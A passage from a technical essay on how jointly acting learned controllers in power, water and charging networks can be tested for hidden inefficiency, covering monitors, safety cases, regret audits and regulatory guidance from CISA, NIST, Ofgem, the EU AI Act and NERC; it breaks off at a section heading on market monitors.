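A trapping region can still give an upper limit on the bill, if somebody calculates the highest bill inside it. Here the highest is 0.91, about 21% above the optimum. A smaller square, from 0.30 to 0.36, also passes the check and lowers the maximum to 0.80, but it no longer contains the optimum. Czechowski and Oliehoek note that any trapping region without dents or holes must contain a point where learning would produce no further change. In this example, that point is the equilibrium, so no such region can guarantee a bill below 0.78.

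The check is easy here because there are only two learned numbers. Czechowski and Oliehoek's rigorous method divides each edge of the region into patches and tests the centre of each. If the result at the centre is decisive enough, given how quickly it can change, it holds for the whole patch. Otherwise the program splits the patch. The work can grow exponentially with the number of learned numbers, which rules out a neural network with thousands of them. Testing a sample of points on the edges takes much less computation, but it isn't a proof.

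### A monitor, a switching rule and a backup

In runtime assurance, a simple monitor watches the system, and a switching rule hands control to a trusted backup before the system reaches a limit. This doesn't require anyone to understand the learned controller. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement in 2001 under the name Simplex, and the standards organisation ASTM has a standard practice for using it in aircraft. The rules around Nashville's speed signs and the fallback in the chiller trials are similar.

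The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the small tank on the hillside overflows at 500 cubic metres and the lower station can add 20 cubic metres a minute. The backup stops the pump, but the pump takes three minutes to run down and delivers another 30 cubic metres in that time. The monitor checks the level once a minute, so another 20 could enter between checks. The switching level must therefore be 500 − 30 − 20 = 450 cubic metres.

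If the monitor reads 449, the learned controller keeps control. A minute later the level is 469 and the backup takes over. The level peaks at 499 and the tank doesn't overflow. This holds even if the learned controller would otherwise pump at full power all day, as long as the sensor is accurate and nothing else fills the tank.

The stations' expensive daytime schedule might keep the tank between 200 and 300 cubic metres. The monitor would then never act, because it only compares the level with 450 and has no information about electricity prices or other schedules, and the utility would keep paying its extra $300 a day. The monitor could even prevent the stations from switching to the cheaper night schedule. If that schedule needs the tank to reach 470 cubic metres for an hour, the backup will interrupt it every night, and controllers that are still learning will come to avoid pumping at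 night.

Several monitors can also interfere with one another. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW carries 69 MW for ordinary customers and 3 MW for each of ten charging batteries, 99 MW in total. Each battery has its own monitor, which stops charging when the line reaches 98 MW and allows it again below 90 MW. Stopping one battery would be enough, but all ten stop at once and the load falls to 69 MW. All ten then start again and the load returns to 99 MW.

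The line never exceeds its rating, so every monitor has worked correctly. Yet the load keeps swinging by 30 MW, which wears out equipment and uses up reserves. The safety devices have produced a failure without a fault. The German and British remedies, staggered thresholds and random delays, would help too. Interactions between protection devices can also cause far more harm, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

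### A monitor that checks the cost

A monitor can check for inefficiency if it has a benchmark. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, built a benchmark for choosing generator outputs. They note that networks trained for this task can average less than 1% extra cost but exceed 100% in the worst case. In their system, one network chooses the outputs and another estimates prices that give a lower bound on the cost of any possible choice.

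Suppose demand is 100 MW for an hour. One plant can produce 60 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour and another can produce 100 MW at $50. The first network assigns 50 MW to each, which costs $4,000. The second network estimates a price of $49. At that price, buyers would pay $4,900 and the plants could make at most $1,140 in profit, all of it at the cheaper plant. Cost equals payment minus profit, so no choice can cost less than $3,760. The first network's choice therefore costs at most $240, or 6.4%, more than the optimum. The monitor can calculate this bound without finding the true optimum, which is $3,800.

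If the operator tolerates 2%, the system rejects this choice and calls a conventional solver. A poor price estimate can only make the monitor too strict, because any price gives a valid lower bound. On a 9,241-bus model based on the European grid, Klamkin and colleagues' system guaranteed an extra cost below 1% and ran up to 925 times as fast as a conventional solver, because it needed the solver for only a small share of cases.

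Klamkin and colleagues' method applies runtime assurance to efficiency, and it avoids the long search that formal verification needs. But they tested it only on a simplified power-flow model, one moment at a time, with a single program choosing every generator's output. A group of separate controllers has no solver to fall back on unless somebody has the authority to overrule them all.

The lower bound doesn't depend on who made the choice, though. A utility could subtract it from the total cost of ten independent controllers' choices to get an upper limit on their efficiency gap for that hour. This would test the controllers in operation without overriding them. The test would need a good model of the network, because one that left out relay settings or a weak line could give a misleading result.

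### What a safety case can include

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its author starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the tank, the claim "the pumps will not flood the tank" might depend on three others that can be supported by tests: the sensor is accurate, the monitor switches at 450 cubic metres, and the pump stops within three minutes. None of the three concerns the learned controller. This is the main advantage of building a safety case around a monitor, but it also means that the case contains almost nothing about how the controller behaves in normal operation.

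The University of York's AMLAS guidance (2021) covers the learned component itself. Developers who follow it start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what the component must do to avoid them. They must then justify the training data, the training process, the tests and the component's deployment. If nobody has listed a poor joint pattern among the hazards, no later step in the process will check for it.

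IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, so an extra $300 a day for electricity doesn't count. The standard also limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. At the third of its four levels, a function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. A group of controllers could waste money for all of that time without it counting as a dangerous failure.

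The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says little about machine learning, apart from advising against using AI to correct faults at the three higher safety integrity levels. A 2024 technical report, *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), sorts AI technology by how well existing safety standards can deal with it, and uses of AI by how much they can affect safety. It also discusses supervising a learned component with a conventional one. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its committee has since worked on a specification that would set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

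Lost margin is easier to include in a safety case than lost money, because it can turn an ordinary outage into damage or a blackout. The safety case can therefore list it as a cause of harm, though it isn't harm in itself. For the line carrying 92 MW, the claim might be that the line stays within its rating after the loss of any neighbouring line, with the learned controllers responding as they would in service. A simulation would show this claim to be false. Excessive wear can be included for the same reason if it could lead to dangerous damage.

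If the concern is only cost, a utility could use an assurance case, a broader format that can argue for properties other than safety. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 standards describe this format. The utility might claim that the controllers' total cost stays within 5% of a central benchmark for 95% of the hours in a year. Evidence about each controller separately could not support that claim, so the utility would have to test the controllers together and repeat the test whenever a supplier changed its software.

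## How to test for an efficiency gap, and how to close it

An operator can start by testing the controllers together in a simulator, before any of them runs real equipment, and finish on the live network. The later tests depend less on a model of the network but take longer and carry more risk. Each test compares the controllers' behaviour with a different alternative, so a group of controllers can pass several tests and still waste money.

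### Retraining from different starts

The easiest test is to retrain the whole group many times from different random starting values and compare the total costs. This requires only the simulator and the reward formulas. If nineteen runs of the hillside pumps end at $1,000 a day and one ends at $700, a better pattern exists and training usually misses it. The true gap is at least $300 a day, and it could be larger because the best run may not be the optimum.

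If all the runs agree, the operator has learned much less. When one start in twenty leads to the better pattern, twenty runs will all miss it 36% of the time. Random starting values may also be too similar, since untrained neural networks all behave more or less at random. Noisy learners may tend to settle on the safer equilibrium rather than the higher-reward one, as in the stag hunt, and more runs of the same kind would repeat that bias.

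Starting the controllers from different behaviour is better. An operator can train the pump controllers to imitate the night schedule, then let them learn freely. If they keep to the schedule, the problem is probably miscoordination, which a convention may fix. If they drift back to daytime pumping, each probably gains by leaving the schedule, so the operator has to look at the rewards.

Testers should also run controllers from separate training runs together. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) reports that in simulated price competition, sellers stop colluding when paired with sellers from other runs, because each had adapted too closely to its training partner. Losing that coordination helps buyers, but a pump trained for the day schedule and one trained for the night schedule would flood the tank between them. A utility faces this mismatch whenever a supplier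 replaces one controller but not the others.

### Comparing with a central benchmark

A central benchmark needs a network model, records of demand, the limits of each device and a list of the actions the operator allows. One optimiser then chooses every action to minimise the total cost.

If the optimiser is given tomorrow's actual demand, part of the gap exists only because the controllers lack that information. A second benchmark, in which the optimiser uses only the forecasts available at the time, shows how much of the gap better control could close. For example, if operation costs $1,000 a day under the controllers, $850 under the optimiser with forecasts, and $800 under the optimiser with perfect foresight, better control could save $150 a day, and saving the other $50 would require better forecasts.

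On a large network, the optimiser may not finish, but it can still give a range for the gap. If the controller's schedule costs $1,000, the best schedule the optimiser has found costs $850, and the optimiser has proved that no schedule can cost less than $820, then the gap is between $150 and $180.

The benchmark must also meet the same safety requirements as the real network. An optimiser that ignores outages may load every line to its rating, which would make controllers that keep some margin look wasteful.

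### Can anyone do better by changing?

In a unilateral deviation test, the operator holds all but one controller fixed, searches for the remaining controller's best behaviour, and records how much it gains. The operator then does the same for each of the others. The test can expose a false equilibrium like those in the simulated electricity markets, but a weak search may miss one.

*Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured such gains in a simulated microgrid. Ten households with solar panels share a battery. In each of five periods, each household uses 2, 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, and the price rises with the group's total purchases. The households learn separately. Each sees the total but not its neighbours' choices. It also knows the price formula, so it can calculate what its other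 options would have earned in that period.

The researchers calculated each policy's deviation gap after 20,000 rounds of training. This gap is the most that one household could gain by switching to its best policy while the others kept theirs. The table compares their method with a standard neural learner and a fixed rule of using 4 kWh when renewable output is high and 2 kWh otherwise.

| Policy | Deviation gap (normalised) | Reward per household (yuan) | Conventional generation (kWh) |
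|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 0.332 | 12.87 | 3.23 |
| Independent Double DQN | 0.812 | 14.63 | 1.11 |
| Renewable-following rule | 1.678 | 13.00 | 0.14 |

The new method has the smallest gap of the policies tested, so it comes closest to an equilibrium. But with the neural learner, the same households earn about 14% more and the conventional plant generates only a third as much. The fixed rule nearly eliminates conventional generation. A deviation test can't detect these differences, because it compares a pattern only with those that one household can reach alone. Several households would have to change together to reach the better patterns, and those patterns may not last, since each household would gain by leaving.

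The gaps are safer to use as a ranking than as sums of money. Huang and colleagues say that multiplying a gap by ten gives the gain in yuan, which would make even the smallest gap worth 3.3 yuan, a quarter of the reward. This conversion is doubtful because it gives 16.8 yuan for the fixed rule, while the study's own payoff formulas allow no household to gain more than about 13.

The comparison leaves out the joint optimum, although the model is small enough for it to be calculated. There are two types of household, with five of each, and households of the same type are interchangeable, so each period has only 441 distinct joint choices.

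A joint deviation test lets two or more controllers change together. It can find improvements that the unilateral test misses, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. Twelve controllers with five alternative settings each have 60 single changes, 1,650 paired changes and 27,500 three-way changes. Testers can narrow the search by starting with the controllers whose actions differ most from the benchmark.

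### Estimating regret from the logs

Deviation tests usually need a simulator, but a regret audit uses records from the real system. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) presents a regret audit for sellers that use pricing algorithms. For each decision, the records must contain the chosen price, the resulting sales and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price.

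The probabilities let an auditor estimate what other choices would have saved. Suppose a controller picks setting B at random in 100 of 1,000 rounds and saves $600 in those rounds. Using B in every round would have saved about $6,000. If setting A saved $4,500 in the other 900 rounds, the controller saved $5,100 in total, so its regret is about $900, or 90 cents a round.

That calculation compares the controller with the best single setting. The audit uses a stricter measure called calibrated regret, which asks whether replacing one choice with another, wherever it occurred, would have helped. In an invented example, half the days are hot and half are cold:

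| Cooling setting | Cost on a hot day | Cost on a cold day |
|---|---|---|
| High | $10 | $20 |
| Medium | $8 | $12 |
| Low | $20 | $4 |

A controller that chooses the high setting on hot days and the low setting on cold days costs $7 a day on average. Every fixed setting would cost at least $10 a day, so the controller has no regret by the weaker measure. But using medium whenever the controller chooses high would cut the average to $6, so its calibrated regret is $1 a day.

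*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that if every party passes, meaning each has low calibrated regret, their joint behaviour approaches a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the parties' choices may be linked, but no party gains by replacing one of its own choices with another. The outcome can still be inefficient. For example, the pair stuck at 7 in the climbing game would pass with zero regret. In some systems, however, low regret does cap the total cost, as the smoothness bounds showed.

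Many trained controllers always take the action with the highest score, so their logs contain no evidence about how other actions would have performed. The 2024 audit required every price to have some chance of selection. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped this requirement by assuming that an untried price would have produced the highest regret consistent with the data. In the paper's market, sales can't rise when the price does, which limits how good an untried price could be. No such rule applies to pump settings, so a utility would need limits from a physical model. Without them, a good controller that never experiments could fail the audit.

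An auditor also needs to know each party's costs. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, sellers with high prices failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow range for their costs, but passed when the range was wide enough to include costs far above the true ones. Not knowing the costs matters less for a utility's own controllers, because the utility wrote their rewards. The standard theory also assumes that each decision affects only the current round, which is a worse problem for batteries and tanks. Finally, the audit needs a lot of data, so it suits controllers that act every few minutes better than it suits a repair schedule.

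Both versions of the audit examine one party at a time, so they can miss collusion that is visible only when parties are compared. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes bidders whose unexplained variations move together, while each bidder's own record looks exactly like an independent bidder's. A test that examines one record at a time flags these bidders no more often than independent ones, however much data it has. In the paper's simulations, regret audits couldn't separate the two groups either.

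Chargers could behave similarly. Suppose ten chargers each use one of ten time slots a night. If they choose independently at random, usually no more than three share a slot. If all ten follow the same random signal, they always start together. Each charger's log shows even use of the ten slots in both cases, so the problem is obvious only to somebody who adds up the load.

### Switching controllers on and off

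Live alternation measures that total directly by running the learned controllers on some days and the old rules on others, as in the chiller trials. It needs good meters and a safe way to switch, but no network model.

An operator with several controllers should also test different combinations of old and learned versions. For two controllers, that means running the old rules on both, the learned version on each one alone, and the learned version on both. If each learned version saves 5 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day alone but the two together save only 2, they are interfering with each other.

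Alternation can mislead when the effects of one day carry over to the next. For example, if a learned controller leaves every battery empty at midnight, the old rules start the next morning at a disadvantage. If a controller keeps learning, one-day trials will also miss patterns that take weeks to form. The test covers only the alternatives somebody thought to try.

### Adopting in steps

Savings can change as more controllers join, so the operator should add them in steps and measure the whole network's performance at each step. To see why in the charging example, suppose every car starts by charging in the late hour, where the cost per unit is always 1, and each learned charger moves to the early hour, where the cost per unit equals the load.

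| Share with learned chargers | Cost per unit for adopters | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A pilot at 25% adoption would show a 19% saving for the network and a 75% saving for the adopters. Full adoption would save nothing. Between 50% and 100%, each new adopter gains or breaks even, so nobody has a reason to stop, and the total is never worse than at the start. Only measuring at each step shows that the network did best at 50% adoption.

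Each step has to last long enough for the controllers to settle, and demand may change in the meantime. The operator can reduce this problem by choosing at random which districts adopt first and comparing them with the rest, provided the districts don't affect one another much. Reversing a step may be hard if customers own the equipment.

### An invented loss audit

In this example, a utility has twelve learned controllers on a distribution network. Two of them set the voltage at the substations that supply the network. The controllers share one reward, which penalises energy lost in the wires. The audit reports losses in gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month.

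| Pattern | Monthly losses |
|---|---|
| Old rules | 4.9 GWh |
| Learned controllers | 4.4 GWh |
| After the best change by any one controller | 4.39 GWh |
| After the best change by two controllers together | 4.1 GWh |
| Central benchmark | 4.0 GWh |

The utility first checks whether the new system is better than the old one. The new system passes because it saves 0.5 GWh, or about 10%. The utility then runs a unilateral deviation test. The system passes again because it is very nearly at an equilibrium: no controller can save more than 0.01 GWh by changing alone.

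The benchmark shows that the network still loses 10% more energy than necessary. The learned controllers have saved 0.5 of a possible 0.9 GWh. At $60 per MWh, the remaining 0.4 GWh costs $24,000 a month.

The joint test finds most of the efficiency gap. If only one of the two substations raises its voltage, current circulates between them and wastes about as much energy as the higher voltage saves. When both raise it together, the same power needs less current, and losses fall by 0.3 GWh, worth $18,000 a month. This may only require a new instruction to the two controllers.

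### When the network model is wrong

The 4.0 GWh benchmark comes from a model, while the utility measured the 4.4 GWh with meters. Suppose the model leaves out 0.3 GWh of transformer losses that occur under any control method. Including them would raise the benchmark to 4.3 GWh and reduce the apparent gap from 0.4 to 0.1 GWh. The opposite error can hide a real gap. If the true optimum is 4.0 GWh but the model adds 0.4 GWh of losses that don't exist, the benchmark rises to 4.4 GWh and the gap disappears.

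The utility can remove this kind of error by calculating both figures with the same model. It enters the controllers' logged actions into the model and compares the resulting losses with the benchmark, so any constant error cancels. It should also check the modelled losses against meter readings.

Errors that affect the two patterns differently are harder to remove. If the model could be wrong by 5% in either direction for each pattern, the learned controllers' losses might be 4.18 GWh and the benchmark's 4.20, which would leave no gap, or 4.62 and 3.80, which would about double the estimated gap. A model that agrees with the meters under the present pattern could still be wrong about the benchmark, which may put more current through lines that the controllers hardly use. The model may also allow something the real network can't do, such as raising the voltage above what an old cable can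 withstand.

A live trial of the paired change would provide better evidence. The expected saving is 10 MWh a day out of about 147. Suppose daily losses still vary by about 15 MWh after the utility adjusts for demand and weather. With fifteen days on each setting, the typical error in the comparison is about 5.5 MWh, which is too large for a confident answer. Forty-five days on each setting, or three months in total, would reduce the error to about 3.2 MWh.

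### Charging for the cost imposed

When controllers have different goals, the most direct remedy is to make each one pay for the cost it imposes on the others, as the toll did in the charging example. At the best split, the toll is 0.5 per unit, so an early charger pays 1 in total.

Late chargers also pay 1, so everyone pays the same as when they all charged in the early hour. The improvement is the 0.25 that the charge collects. If the utility returns it equally to all customers, each pays 0.75 on average. A refund paid only to early chargers would cancel the charge.

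The right charge also depends on who pays it. Two companies that each control half the demand already account for the cost they add to their own chargers, so each should pay only for its effect on the other company, which is 0.25 per unit at the best split. If the utility charged them the 0.5 meant for small users, they would cut the early load to one third, and the bill, excluding the charge, would be 0.78, the same as with no charge.

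On a real network, the imposed cost changes with time and place. To calculate it, a utility needs a model as good as the one behind the benchmark, and applying it may require a new tariff. A utility that owns the controllers can instead use the same idea in training, by rewarding each controller according to how much worse the total would have been without its action. Garrido-Merchán relates such charges to a similar training method, the counterfactual baseline. Neither the charge nor the training reward would fix the two substations, because they already share a reward that counts the full cost.

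### Sharing the reward

A single owner can include some of the other controllers' results in each controller's reward. Pretorius and colleagues describe this as a weight between 0, where the reward depends only on the controller's own result, and 1, where its neighbours' results count as much as its own.

A small weight may close little of the gap. If each of the two charging companies counted a tenth of the other's bill, the early load would fall from 0.667 to 0.645, which closes about a quarter of the gap. A weight of one half would close about four fifths. The result for one tenth agrees with the simulated water plant, where most systems remained inefficient at that weight.

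A full weight removes the conflict but makes it harder for each controller to learn the effect of its own actions, as happened on the large simulated grids. Shared rewards also aren't suitable for companies that are supposed to compete, because rival battery owners whose software maximised their combined profit would be acting as a cartel.

### Adding a coordinator

The substations need two controllers to change together, and a coordinator like the one tested on simulated grids can make them do so. A coordinator is practical at the substations because one utility owns all twelve controllers, but it also needs communication links.

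A coordinator can also become a single point of failure. If the one in the loss audit stopped working and the controllers safely returned to their old pattern, the utility would lose at most about 13 MWh a day. A wrong instruction is more dangerous because it can reach all twelve controllers at once, so local limits should apply to the coordinator's instructions too. If thousands of devices switch to their fallback in the same second, they could also cause a disturbance much like the one German engineers feared from solar inverters.

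Some problems can be solved with something much simpler than a coordinator. Suppose two chargers share a cable that can supply only one at a time, and each picks one of two hours at random every night. They clash on half of all nights. If both follow a published calendar that alternates which charger goes first, they never clash, and neither gains by ignoring the calendar if the other follows it. The calendar also works when the communication link fails.

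### Narrower ranges and deliberate variety

An operator can also limit what each controller may do. If each charging company could put no more than 0.25 in the early hour, the two would reach the best split without any fee or message. But the limit can become outdated. If the late hour's cost later rose from 1 to 1.8, the companies would pay 1.15 in total with the limit and 1.00 without it. In the RAND simulation, narrow allowed ranges prevented the collapse but kept performance well below the best level.

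Deliberate variety means using different software, training data or timing so that controllers don't all make the same choice. Xu and colleagues tested twenty language models as bidders in a simulated auction. After accounting for the information available to all bidders, they found a correlation of 0.053 between two copies of the same model and almost none between different models.

A correlation of 0.053 is small for any one pair, but it could matter in a large group. Suppose a thousand chargers each vary by about 3 kilowatts (kW) around their average load. Their total load varies by about 95 kW if they vary independently, but by about 700 kW if every pair has a correlation of 0.053. Bidding models may be a poor guide to chargers, so a utility would have to measure the correlation in its own equipment.

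However, variety requires the utility to test and maintain more products, some of which will be worse than the best one available. It helps only when controllers should avoid doing the same thing, as with chargers on a crowded cable. The hillside pumps need to follow the same schedule, and buying them from different suppliers could make that harder.

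## What regulators and operators can require

An operator can run most of these tests on its own equipment without asking anyone. It has less reason to do so if its customers pay for the waste, and no single company can test a network that several companies share. Regulators can help with both problems. So far they have mostly asked each company to show that its own AI systems are safe and well managed, which can leave a poor joint pattern undetected. Older oversight of grid reliability and electricity markets comes closer to detecting one.

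### What the security agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for companies that use AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies.

The agencies warn about drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. They advise operators to establish a "known good state" and to watch for unsafe or unusual behaviour. This should catch a controller that gets worse, but it wouldn't help with the hillside pumps if the operator had recorded their daytime schedule as the known good state.

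The agencies advise operators to test first on dedicated test systems, then on realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then on working equipment. They mention that closer links between automated actions can make cascading failures more likely, but they don't recommend testing several learned controllers together or comparing the result with the best possible one.

A hypothetical project in the guidance shows why that comparison matters. A company wants AI to predict when a generator will need maintenance, and its targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. In the simulated maintenance study, the separate learners would have met this cost target on the most redundant system, even though costs were still about 10% higher than under the near-optimal plan.

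The agencies also want operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. A person can approve tomorrow's pumping schedule, but not every decision for Nashville's 67 speed signs, which together require about two a second. A reviewer who approves actions one at a time could also miss that they work poorly together, because each may look reasonable by itself. Reviewing the network's total cost every month would be a better use of the reviewer's time.

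CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, covering performance as well as safety. A performance threshold could reveal an efficiency gap. If the hillside utility set its threshold at 5% above the central benchmark, the pumps would exceed it immediately, since their cost of $1,000 a day is 43% above the $700 benchmark. If it based the threshold on the cost under the old rules instead, the pumps might stay within it for years. Returning to the old rules would save money only if they cost less, so the utility should first find out why the pumps exceeded the threshold.

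### Terms for a supplier's contract

An operator doesn't have to wait for a regulator. The agencies recommend contracts that make suppliers disclose the AI features in their products and let the operator switch them off. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can act inappropriately. A utility that wants to test controllers together could add four terms:

- a copy of the controller that runs in the utility's simulator, which need not reveal how it works inside
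- a list of everything the reward counts
- logs of the controller's measurements and actions, with the probability of each action if it chooses at random
- notice of software updates, early enough to repeat the joint tests

Small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. They could buy as a group, or a regulator could publish standard terms. Without the simulator copy, a utility that uses products from several suppliers could only test them together on the live network.

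### NIST's planned guide

*Concept Note*, by Sheh and Stanley (2026) of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a proposed guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The guide would adapt NIST's existing voluntary AI risk management framework for infrastructure operators and help them tell suppliers what they need. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed only the concept note in June 2026, and no draft seems to have followed since.

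The note emphasises predictable behaviour, rigorous testing and systems that fail safely. One of its examples is an AI system for optimisation that copes gracefully with adverse conditions and alerts its supervisors. An inefficient equilibrium can last even when conditions are good, so such a system might never send an alert.

Another example is closer to the problem because it accounts for harm to a neighbouring system. It is a simulation that helps manage data centres in an emergency without overloading the local utility's equipment. The note doesn't mention tests of several learned controllers on one network. NIST has asked for use cases and for gaps in existing guidance, so operators can propose such tests before it writes the guide.

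### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem regulates the gas and electricity industries in Great Britain. Its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), sets out good practice for energy companies and their suppliers. It creates no new duties, because Ofgem considers its existing rules adequate for now. Companies that follow it would have risk assessments, test results, performance measures and records of how the AI reached its decisions.

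Parts of the guidance apply well to failure without a fault. Ofgem warns that when nobody can see how a system reaches its output, bad operation can be "indistinguishable from normal operation" without extra checks. Its example is a language model that makes things up. Ofgem also tells companies to consider whether introducing AI could lead people to overreport good results.

Among other checks, Ofgem suggests using a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment. A twin that predicts the controllers' usual behaviour can detect drift. To detect an efficiency gap, it would also have to calculate their cheapest joint behaviour, which Ofgem doesn't ask for.

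An older rule, in British distribution licences since 2015, may be more useful. It requires network companies to keep energy losses as low as reasonably practicable. This covers waste even when every device works, whether an engineer or a training algorithm wrote the control rule. A central benchmark would help Ofgem decide what is practicable. The companies have little financial reason to calculate one themselves, because electricity suppliers buy the lost energy and pass its cost on to customers.

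### Ofgem asks about the whole system

In June 2026 Ofgem asked the industry how companies should show that their AI works well in practice. Its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), is not binding. Ofgem wants assurance to consider "system-level behaviour" and how risks spread between connected systems, as well as the performance of individual models. The document also reports that methods for monitoring AI in real time are limited and that there is little agreement on what counts as sufficient evidence.

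The deadline for responses was 12 August. Ofgem planned to publish its conclusions in autumn 2026 and, if the case was strong, to consult on detailed guidance in early 2027. Ofgem could use that guidance to ask for joint tests, but it could also mention system-level behaviour and leave each company to define it.

Ofgem also discusses particular uses of AI with companies and independent experts. Its *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises a session held in July, where participants concluded that AI should support decisions while people remain accountable for them, and that nobody should base a major investment on a recommendation they can't explain or challenge. These are participants' views rather than Ofgem's policy, and they concern investment decisions. A company can spend weeks examining a plan for a new substation, but it can't examine each decision that way when a controller changes a battery's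 output every five minutes.

Ofgem is also going ahead with a pilot of a technical sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can test AI before using it on live systems. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox* reports that respondents to the consultation were mainly concerned with practical matters, such as access to data and the use of synthetic data. The sandbox would be a good place to run several companies' controllers on one simulated network. If companies test there one at a time, the sandbox, like their own tests, won't show how the controllers affect one another.

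### Two consultancies respond

Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026) recommends sector-wide monitoring. It argues that only Ofgem can spot some problems, such as those that arise because many companies use the same model, data or supplier. It also warns that similar trading strategies can harm a market even when each company's exposure looks small. Frontier is a consultancy that discusses AI deployment with companies, so it has a commercial interest in how Ofgem regulates AI.

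Frontier distinguishes monitoring, which checks whether a system performs as expected, from review, which determines whether the company should still run it that way. A system can stay within its original limits after a better option has appeared. No amount of monitoring would find a problem with the hillside pumps, but a review that included the night schedule would.

Whether a review includes it depends on what the AI system is compared with. Frontier Economics would normally compare the system with the previous process or with another feasible way to set it up. Companies will find it easier to compare it with the previous process, which will usually also make the system look better. Ofgem could ask for both comparisons, at least where several controllers share a network.

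Oxera, another economics consultancy, recommends continuous monitoring, system-level testing and replacing vague aims with numerical limits. It also wants Ofgem to clarify how responsibility is divided between energy companies and their AI suppliers. This matters when two suppliers' products work well separately but interact badly, because each supplier can show that its own product met its specification.

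### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act places binding duties mostly on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Its high-risk category includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must assess their risks, test and document them, and design them to record logs and allow human oversight.

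Utilities and road operators don't have to meet these duties yet. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for safety components built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

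### Is a wasteful controller a safety component?

A controller that can only waste energy probably doesn't count as high-risk. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that, for the Commission, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A controller that schedules pumping for when electricity is cheap doesn't have that purpose, and it doesn't meet the second test if the worst it can do is run up the electricity bill.

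A controller that could flood a street might qualify, even if the utility bought it to save money. But the European Commission's reading comes from draft guidelines of May 2026, and the Commission says that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

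The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to the Parliament's summary, AI features that only optimise a product's performance won't automatically be high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* links this change to a new Article 6(1a), which applies from August 2028. Article 6(1) covers products, while the infrastructure category comes under Article 6(2), so the new provision may not affect utilities. Either way, a controller whose failure can only waste energy is unlikely to be high-risk.

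A bigger gap is that the Act classifies each system separately. A single solar inverter that switches off endangers nobody, but Germany's inverters could together have removed about 9 GW of generation within seconds. Thousands of small learned devices could likewise stay outside the high-risk category because none of them is dangerous on its own.

Even when systems fall inside the category, the rules wouldn't necessarily reveal a poor joint pattern. The required risk assessment covers health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider can leave extra cost out of it. But providers must also monitor their systems after sale and, "where relevant", analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. This provision deals directly with joint behaviour and could reveal lost margin if the loss created a safety risk. The required logs might help with other tests.

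### Are slow losses a reportable incident?

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, probably doesn't require some failures of learned controllers to be reported. It requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which are those that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights protections, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Overpaying by $300 a day for electricity is none of these. Neither is carrying 92 MW on a line rated at 100 MW, although this leaves the line exposed to an outage. Even a blackout that lasts a few hours might not count as irreversible, though it could still qualify because of the harm it caused.

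Incident reports are therefore a poor way to find failures without a fault. The grid operators' own scale did not capture the warning signs before the Iberian blackout, and the Act's thresholds are higher still. To find out about slow losses, a regulator would have to ask for regular figures, such as total losses, equipment operations and the smallest margin each month.

### Half-hourly checks on the North American grid

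In the United States, binding rules already require grid operators to look for lost margin. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for large transmission grids, and they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses, at least every thirty minutes, the grid's present condition and what would happen after possible outages.

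If such an assessment correctly predicts how batteries and other devices would respond to an outage, it should flag the line carrying 92 MW, whether people, fixed rules or learned controllers put the line in that state.

NERC's reliability standards generally cover equipment at 100 kilovolts and above and exclude local distribution, where learned devices are most likely to run unsupervised. They also set no limit on avoidable costs. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations is only advisory.

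### Market monitors look for poor outcomes

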